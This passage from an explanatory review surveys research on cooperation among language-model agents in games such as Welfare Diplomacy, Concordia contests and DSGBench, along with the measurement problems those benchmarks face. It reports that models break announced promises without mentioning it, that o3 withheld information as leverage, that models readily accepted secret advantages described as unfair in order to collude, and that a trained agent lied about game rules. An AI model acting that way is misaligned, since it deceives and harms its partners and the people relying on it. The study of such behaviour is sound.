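- Under mediation, a player can delegate its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator might keep the peace if both players delegate but attack on behalf of a player who delegates alone, so nobody gains by refusing to delegate.
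- Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone attacker must pay its victim 2 points, attacking a peaceful neighbor yields 1 point instead of 3, and keeping the peace is best whatever the other player does.

For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a version, the players voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

The researchers prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires the fuller records. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theorem does not predict which equilibrium language models will play.

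In the following table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average covers the four dilemmas, and the last two columns show the payoffs from two of them on the same scale.

| Mechanism | Average | After selection | Prisoner's dilemma (two players) | Public goods (three players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
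| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Contracts had the highest average and were the only mechanism that worked as well with three players as with two. Repetition did far worse in the three-player game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pool. In that game, a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. The two games also differ in other ways, so the number of players may not explain the whole drop.

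The "after selection" column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common. The few cooperators died out without a mechanism, but the models that cooperated well took over when there was repetition, mediation or contracts. This is encouraging, but the simulation contained only the six original models, none of which was built to exploit the others.

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost all the time, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it mostly free-rode in the public goods game. Reasoning had made a clear difference in the earlier public goods study, but it did not among the recent models here. Defection was also the correct choice, since the models played once and the prompt asked for points. GPT-4o did worst under mediation and contracts,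 partly because it often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating was in its interest.

Reputation failed, and models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts state the new incentives openly, while a reputation system leaves each agent to interpret other players' histories. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these implementations, and tests against deceptive opponents are still in progress.

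A binding contract that uses payments to secure cooperation can leave one partner worse off than having no deal. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between runs.

A binding agreement also has to be worth accepting, which depends on the scoring rule. In *Age of LLM*, accepting a peace offer ends the war at once as a draw, so the other side has no chance to cheat. Models accepted only one of 14 such offers. A win scores three times as much as a draw, so if a loss scores zero, a player should refuse whenever it estimates its chance of winning at more than one in three.

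### Training agents to reciprocate

Contracts need an enforcer, which agents from different companies may not have. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used three two-player games of ten rounds each to try to train agents that would cooperate but punish greed themselves.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it more reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent learns from its own results that defecting scores higher in any single round, but doesn't account for its partner also learning to defect. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games, although they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

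One of the games, Trust-and-Split, also involves conversation. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand but 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. When the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, each player averages 50 points a round over a long game. When both always claim all ten, each averages 27.5. Agents with ordinary training described their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

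The researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which some of them had helped develop for small neural networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average in comparable games. Leaving out some discounting, the method gives each action this credit during training:

Credit = A_own + β × A_other × H

A_own and A_other are the advantages for the agent and for the other player, H is the sum of the agent's own recent advantages, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the other player, and β is 1. If the agent has been doing well lately and H is 2, the credit is −1 + (1 × 2 × 3) = 5, so training encourages generosity. If the other player has been greedy and H is −2, the credit is −1 + (1 × −2 × 3) = −7, so training discourages it. When the researchers set β to 0, every run ended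 in greed.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The generous agents had learned to maximize the pair's combined reward.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocating and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocating and reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocating and generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

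A greedy agent did very well against a generous one but earned only 30.0 against a reciprocating one, while two reciprocating agents earned 41.6 each. To check that an opponent could no longer gain from greed, the researchers froze a reciprocating agent and trained a new opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent learned to cooperate. When they trained an opponent the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the opponent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and claimed the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it.

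Two of the eight training runs still ended in greed, and three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo 3, broke down completely. The reciprocating agents also took some advantage of generous partners. Still, these results are better evidence of resistance to defectors than peaceful self-play, because the researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

### What talk can and cannot secure

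Messages raised welfare in Welfare Diplomacy, but they did not protect GPT-4's agents from an exploiter. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied non-binding messages in simpler games. Four small models from different families each played four two-player games in six settings, such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 matches, the players sent each other a short message before every round. The players did not know that each match would last ten rounds.

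The researchers measured how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady.

Much of the average effect came from Qwen and Granite, which switched actions almost every round when they had no messages, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages lowered their switching rates by 83 and 74 percentage points, but those of Gemma and Falcon by only 15 and 8. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions, even unrelated statements such as "The sky is blue" lowered its expected switching by 7 points, compared with 13 for a real message from its partner.

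The steadier behavior was also more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 42% to 72%. In another 20% of rounds, one player still defected while the other cooperated. The study tested messages only between willing partners. It included no player whose aim was to exploit the other, so it doesn't show whether messages would restrain such a player.

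Tewolde and colleagues do not count cheap talk as a way to solve social dilemmas because a message does not change the payoffs. Models often break their word when they have good reason to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine leading models departed from their announced actions in about 57% of scenarios in one-shot games. Most of the models did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi and colleagues) found that some models in repeated games treated announcements as binding while others did not. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

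### From small games to seven players

None of these studies used Welfare Diplomacy, but some of their lessons probably apply to it. Contracts look the most promising because they can work even in the last year, whereas repetition and learned reciprocity depend on future rounds and everyone in Welfare Diplomacy knows when the game will end. A power that uses a unit it has kept for defense to seize a neighbor's center in the final year gains one point. If a contract then transfers two of its points to the neighbor, it loses one overall. The software would have to allow players to transfer Welfare Points, an option Mukobi and colleagues considered and left out. Because the software would also enforce the contracts, a peaceful result would be weaker evidence of whether the agents can defend themselves.

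Formal contracts would also make cheating easier to detect. Kramár and colleagues' agents could check each order against a list of permitted moves, whereas a language model that has only an informal promise of peace must decide whether a fleet near its coast breaks that promise.

Punishment by the players is harder to arrange, though it need not lose the group many points. In the earlier example, an exploiter holds 11 centers and disbanded its army in 1906. If the other six powers each build one unit that winter and disband it a year later, they give up six points in total. If those units retake six centers in 1907, the group gains 24 points by the end of 1910. But as in the toy game, each power may prefer to leave the fighting to the others. The powers could agree by message who attacks where and who gets which center, but any of them could still decline to attack.

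Punishment is easier to target in Diplomacy than in the public goods game, because players can attack the defector alone. But an army sent against the defector may alarm a neutral neighbor, which might then arm too. In Piche and colleagues' method, an agent has only one other player to reward or punish. With seven players, it would need to track how each of six others behaves, and their interests overlap.

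A researcher could test punishment by repeating the 2023 exploiter experiment with some agents instructed to rebuild and counterattack whenever anyone seizes a center. Varying the number of these punishers from one to six, with ordinary agents in the remaining seats, would show how many it takes before exploitation stops benefiting the exploiter. A majority was enough in Kramár and colleagues' games but might not be here, because disarmed players cannot respond until winter.

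## Reading the scores as a measure of cooperative capability

Mukobi and colleagues designed Welfare Diplomacy to measure cooperative capabilities, which they define as skills that help agents achieve shared goals. Their examples include finding plans that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another, designing contracts that give agents a reason to keep an agreement, and settling disputes over which good agreement to choose. They measured these skills mainly by the welfare a group earned.

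But an agent can earn a lot of welfare without any of these skills. The researchers' hard-coded disarming program outscored every language model they tested. A high self-play score alone does not show whether an agent is skilled or simply inclined to disarm.

### Four agents and three tests

The table covers four simple hypothetical agents that all start by occupying neutral centers. It shows how well each should do when it plays copies of itself, when one player defects, and when it plays with strangers.

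| Agent | Welfare in self-play | Exploitability | Play with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disarms | As high as possible | High | Good with peaceful players, poor with aggressive ones |
| Always fights | Close to zero | Low | Earns little and takes centers from others |
| Disarms and retaliates | As high as possible | Low, if enough players retaliate in time | Good with peaceful players, better protected against aggressive ones |
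| Disarms only with copies of itself | As high as possible | Low against an obvious outsider, high against a copy that turns | Poor even with peaceful players |

Self-play welfare distinguishes only the agent that always fights from the others. Exploitability distinguishes the agent that always disarms from the one that retaliates. A researcher who wants to identify the agent that trusts only its copies has to place it with peaceful strangers and see whether it still disarms.

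Exploitability can mislead researchers who read it without the welfare score. The agent that always fights has low exploitability because a defector gains little against it, but it isn't cooperative. Its exploitability is still slightly above zero, because if everyone else keeps as many units as centers, a player that disbands one unit in the first winter earns a point that nobody can take back. The formula counts that point as a gain from defecting, even though the player earned it by acting more peacefully than the others.

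The 2023 exploiter might also fool the agent that disarms only with copies, because it would look like a copy until it attacked.

Even a fixed program could pass all three tests if its author wrote good enough rules for retaliation, but it would still have trouble with bargaining. Copies of one program never compete for Bulgaria because their author decided in advance which of them gets it. If two programs have different authors, both might try to take Bulgaria and block each other for ten years. Pairing an agent with strangers therefore tests bargaining as well as trust, especially if some of them are trying to take the same centers.

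### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest test of this kind, a 2024 contest that used Concordia rather than Diplomacy. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a language model, the game master, determines what happens. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

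Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with nine billion parameters. The teams wrote only the scaffolding around it, such as its memory and the questions it had to answer before acting, so differences between agents came from the scaffolding rather than the underlying model.

The scenarios belonged to five families, which the organizers labeled in advance with the skills they expected each to require.

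| Family | What the players do | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Play short dilemma games and talk between rounds | Persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behavior, calculation |
| Pub coordination | Choose a pub with friends who prefer different ones | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
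| Labor action | Decide whether to strike or keep working | Discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance of two villages against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams could practice on public scenarios, but the organizers judged the agents on 14 new ones with different settings and players. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent made up most of the group, and the organizers' characters filled the remaining places. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority. Most of the other characters were open to cooperation, but some were not. A resident test with uncooperative characters resembles the exploiter experiment. Visitor tests measure whether an agent can fit in with characters who already have established habits.

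At least two teams built something like the fourth agent in the table. Secret AIgent tried to detect its own clones and cooperate with them. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. They ranked 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first phase, counting a baseline agent. This suggests that recognizing friends did not help much here, though both agents may have had other weaknesses.

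The organizers rescaled each score so that 0 was the worst theoretically possible result in a scenario and 1 was the best. The average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational agent." The official ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess and compare players by their wins and losses against one another.

Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, and each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Discouraging antisocial behavior means recognizing and punishing uncooperative acts, which the GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy also failed to do. Smith and colleagues estimate that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and that the worst stood out for their weakness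 at discouraging antisocial behavior.

These estimates are less precise than they look, because the labels overlap with the families. The persuasion label applies to every family except haggling, and the coordination label applies only to the pub scenarios. If agents did badly in the pub scenarios because Gemma failed to track which pubs were closed, the analysis could count that as poor coordination.

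An agent that does well with one set of partners may do much worse with another. In the contest's second phase, the five best agents and the baseline played one another. The leader of the first phase came last of the six by Elo and fourth under three voting methods that the organizers tried as a check. The agent that had been fourth by Elo in the first phase won the second under every method. Its author had designed it to look for common ground between the other players while still accounting for its own expected profit.

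Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the public examples. Gemma 2 was small even for a 2024 model and sometimes wrote irrelevant answers. The results are weak evidence of how persuasive late-2026 models are, but the method would work just as well for them.

### Unable or unwilling to help

An agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks the skill or the will. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate these causes in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by automating parts of a task.

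Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of the 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending a piece costs the sender nothing and earns the sender nothing, and the sender keeps a copy, but the prompt instructs everyone to maximize the company's total revenue.

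The best policy is to ask for everything needed, send whatever others ask for and submit tasks immediately. A simple program that does this completes 204 tasks. A fixed script gets the top score here, as disarming does in Welfare Diplomacy.

The researchers then ran two more versions. In one, the software sent all the necessary requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the program's 204.

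| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 differed most clearly. Flash did well when the software asked on its behalf, so it was willing to share but poor at asking. o3 did well only when the software shared on its behalf. General ability did not predict the normal scores, which had a correlation of only 0.16 with a popular chatbot ranking across the eight models.

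Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but chose to withhold information. The evidence is strongest for o3. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

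The evidence that o3-mini refused to share information is much weaker. In the normal version it answered 94.6% of requests, and its private notes almost never mentioned withholding anything. Automating the requests should have made its work easier, but its output fell by about two-thirds. It also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95.4%. Refusing to share cannot explain that drop, since those tasks were ready to submit. The number of automatic requests may have distracted it.

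Even o3 may have misunderstood the rules. In one note it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need," but agents keep a copy of what they send. The printed instructions use the word "transfer" and don't mention this, though an agent could have worked it out from its own list. What looks like unwillingness to share could partly be a sensible response to the mistaken belief that sending information means losing it.

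GPT-5-mini's results also make it hard to separate ability to cooperate from willingness. Its output rose by 74.5% with the bonus and by 99.3% when the prompt instead stated the best policy, including sending what others ask for. Its lower output without either change may reflect a failure to identify the cooperative actions rather than an unwillingness to take them.

A researcher could use the same approach in Welfare Diplomacy. The software might announce each capture in plain words, such as "Germany has taken London from England." If agents then rearmed, they had earlier failed to notice the captures. The software might also draft a joint counterattack and ask each player only to accept or refuse its part. An agent willing to cooperate might still refuse, because it can lose Welfare Points by joining. To interpret a refusal, the researcher would have to check what the agent would have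 earned by joining and make sure the prompt explained the consequences.

### How DSGBench scores alliances and betrayals

Recording alliances and betrayals directly might seem a better measure of cooperation than welfare. DSGBench, a 2025 set of six games that reuses the Welfare Diplomacy prompts, does this with five measures, which Tang and colleagues define as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Counts toward |
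|---|---|---|
| Center count | Number of supply centers the player holds | Strategic planning |
| Welfare score | Player's welfare as a share of the maximum possible | Strategic planning |
| Betrayal rate | Betrayals as a share of all relevant actions | Social reasoning |
| Alliance stability | Time in alliances as a share of the whole game | Team collaboration |
| Alliance duration | Total time in alliances | Team collaboration |

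The benchmark rescales each measure between its theoretical minimum and maximum, then combines them with weights. Each model plays ten matches per scenario against built-in programs or GPT-4o mini, so the scores at least come from games with other agents.

The welfare score fits a game without a winner, where each player's goal is to earn welfare. The center count fits less well, because a power with ten centers and ten units gets a high count but earns no Welfare Points that year. The benchmark's description of Diplomacy still lists 18 centers as the condition for victory, which would explain the center count, but that condition belongs to the standard game.

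The other measures have a more basic problem, because the paper does not define an alliance or a betrayal. Suppose Italy keeps the peace with everyone for ten years and never gives or receives a support order. Italy was in alliances for the whole game if an alliance means a nonaggression pact, but was never in one if it means mutual support, as in the 2015 study of human games. Disarmed players cannot support anyone, so the second definition would give the most peaceful groups the lowest scores.

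A definition based on what agents believe would be no better. In one of the 2023 games with exploiters, Turkey still counted Russia as an ally after Russia had taken all of Turkey's centers, so such a definition would rate that alliance as very stable.

The two alliance measures, time in alliances and the share of the game spent in them, also contain the same information. In a game of fixed length, they are identical after rescaling, so including both only gives alliances more weight.

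The definition of the betrayal rate leaves open whether to divide by diplomatic actions or by all actions, with a note that "this needs to be specified." The printed formula also has no step that turns a high betrayal rate into a low score. Unless the software does this elsewhere, an agent that betrayed others more often would get more credit for social reasoning.

In one of the benchmark's sample games, Germany responds to a Russian attack in 1904 by writing that it must rebuild its defenses and prepare a counteroffensive to retake Budapest. It then discusses with France, Austria and England where to place new units. GPT-4's agents did not respond this way in the two exploiter games that Mukobi and colleagues describe. The benchmark's measures can't record this kind of response, and the sample doesn't show whether the counteroffensive took place. A useful benchmark would count how often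 victims and their neighbors planned a counteroffensive and how often they carried it out.

Researchers could also tie betrayals to specific promises, counting one when a player enters another's supply center while a promise not to attack is in force. That definition works whether or not the game has a winner. It would not count failures to help, so a botched support order would no longer be recorded as a betrayal.

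### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Players can also cooperate to harm others. Mukobi and colleagues call this collusion and do not want a test of cooperation to reward it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) defines collusion by its effect on payoffs, which rise for the colluding players and fall for the others.

Two invented deals between France and Germany show the difference. In the first, each disbands two units that guard their shared border. In the second, both have already disarmed. They secretly rebuild, split Italy's four centers and disarm again. The table shows points per year before and after each deal, leaving out the years of fighting.

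| Deal | France | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove border units | 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 10 → 14 |
| Split Italy's centers | 5 → 7 | 5 → 7 | 4 → 0 | 14 → 14 |

France and Germany each gain two points a year from either deal. Both deals may require the same skills, such as finding a plan, agreeing on shares and trusting a partner. To distinguish the two deals, a measure has to include what happens to Italy as well as how well the two allies work together.

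The payoff definition also counts some defensive alliances as collusion. If six powers join forces to take back centers from an exploiter, they gain and the exploiter loses. This differs from the case of Italy because the exploiter could have avoided the loss by keeping the peace, and Italy could not. A researcher should therefore record what the target did before the others joined forces against it.

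Zeng and Rudzicz separate willingness to collude from what happens afterward. They offered models an optional secret advantage to share with one partner in two four-player games, one purely competitive and one that mixed competition with upkeep of a shared resource. The offer described the advantage as unfair to the other players, and either partner could refuse without penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted the secret advantage at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused it. When four smaller models kept playing with the advantage, partners coordinated against the others, and rewards became less equal.

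The refusals depended heavily on wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted one kind of advantage every time and another 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the first 58% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Four newer models also refused the offer when the advantage was labeled unfair and accepted it without that label.

Claude also refused help that was openly available to every player on equal terms, whereas Qwen always accepted it. Claude's refusals were therefore not good evidence that it could tell fair help from unfair help. They still protected other players. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude as its partner for one of the advantages, and because of Claude's refusals, only 3% of those partnerships went ahead.

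These results are about a choice in a game, and models may treat unfair advantages as part of the fun, much as people do. But the results show why researchers shouldn't take a model's willingness to work with a partner as a sign of good intentions toward everyone. In Welfare Diplomacy, a model that readily accepts proposals could accept the second deal as easily as the first.

### For and against a single score

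Developers and readers often want a single score because it makes models easy to compare and progress easy to follow. A single score also makes it harder to advertise a model's best result and leave out the rest. Reinforcement learning requires a reward, which is in effect a single score. Mukobi and colleagues hoped that Welfare Diplomacy would encourage cooperative skills in training as well as measure them, and a long list of separate results would be hard to train on.

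An overall score depends on how someone chooses to combine its parts. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the highest overall score on DSGBench, 56.2 to GPT-4o's 54.1. But GPT-4o leads Gemini by 23 points in social reasoning and 12 in team collaboration, the two dimensions closest to cooperation. Gemini makes up the difference mostly in strategic planning and adaptive learning. A reader who chose a cooperative agent by overall score would therefore pick the wrong one by the benchmark's own measures.

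Different ways of combining the same results can produce different rankings. Smith and colleagues reanalyzed the first phase of the Concordia contest with several ranking methods. The eventual winner came fourth by Elo, second by one voting method, eighth by another, and 13th by an experimental method that treated every run as a separate vote.

A single score also encourages shortcuts. The easiest way for agents trained only on self-play welfare to score well would be to disarm at once and trust everyone, while agents trained only on low exploitability might never disarm. Reporting both scores removes these shortcuts, but an agent that disarms only with copies of itself could still score well on both.

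A better single score might be the average number of points an agent earns across a fixed mix of partners, including copies of itself, peaceful strangers and aggressive ones. The choice of mix would decide some of the rankings. Suppose a trusting agent earns 45 points in games with peaceful partners and 15 with aggressive ones, while a more guarded agent earns 40 and 35. If one game in ten has aggressive partners, the trusting agent leads by 42 to 39.5. The two agents tie if one game in five does, and if half of the games do, the guarded agent leads by 37.5 to 30.

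Nobody knows how often agents will meet hostile partners once companies and governments use them to negotiate, so no single mix of partners is clearly right for calculating an average score. Researchers can publish the results for each type of partner along with the average, so that readers who expect more hostility than the researchers did can recalculate the ranking.
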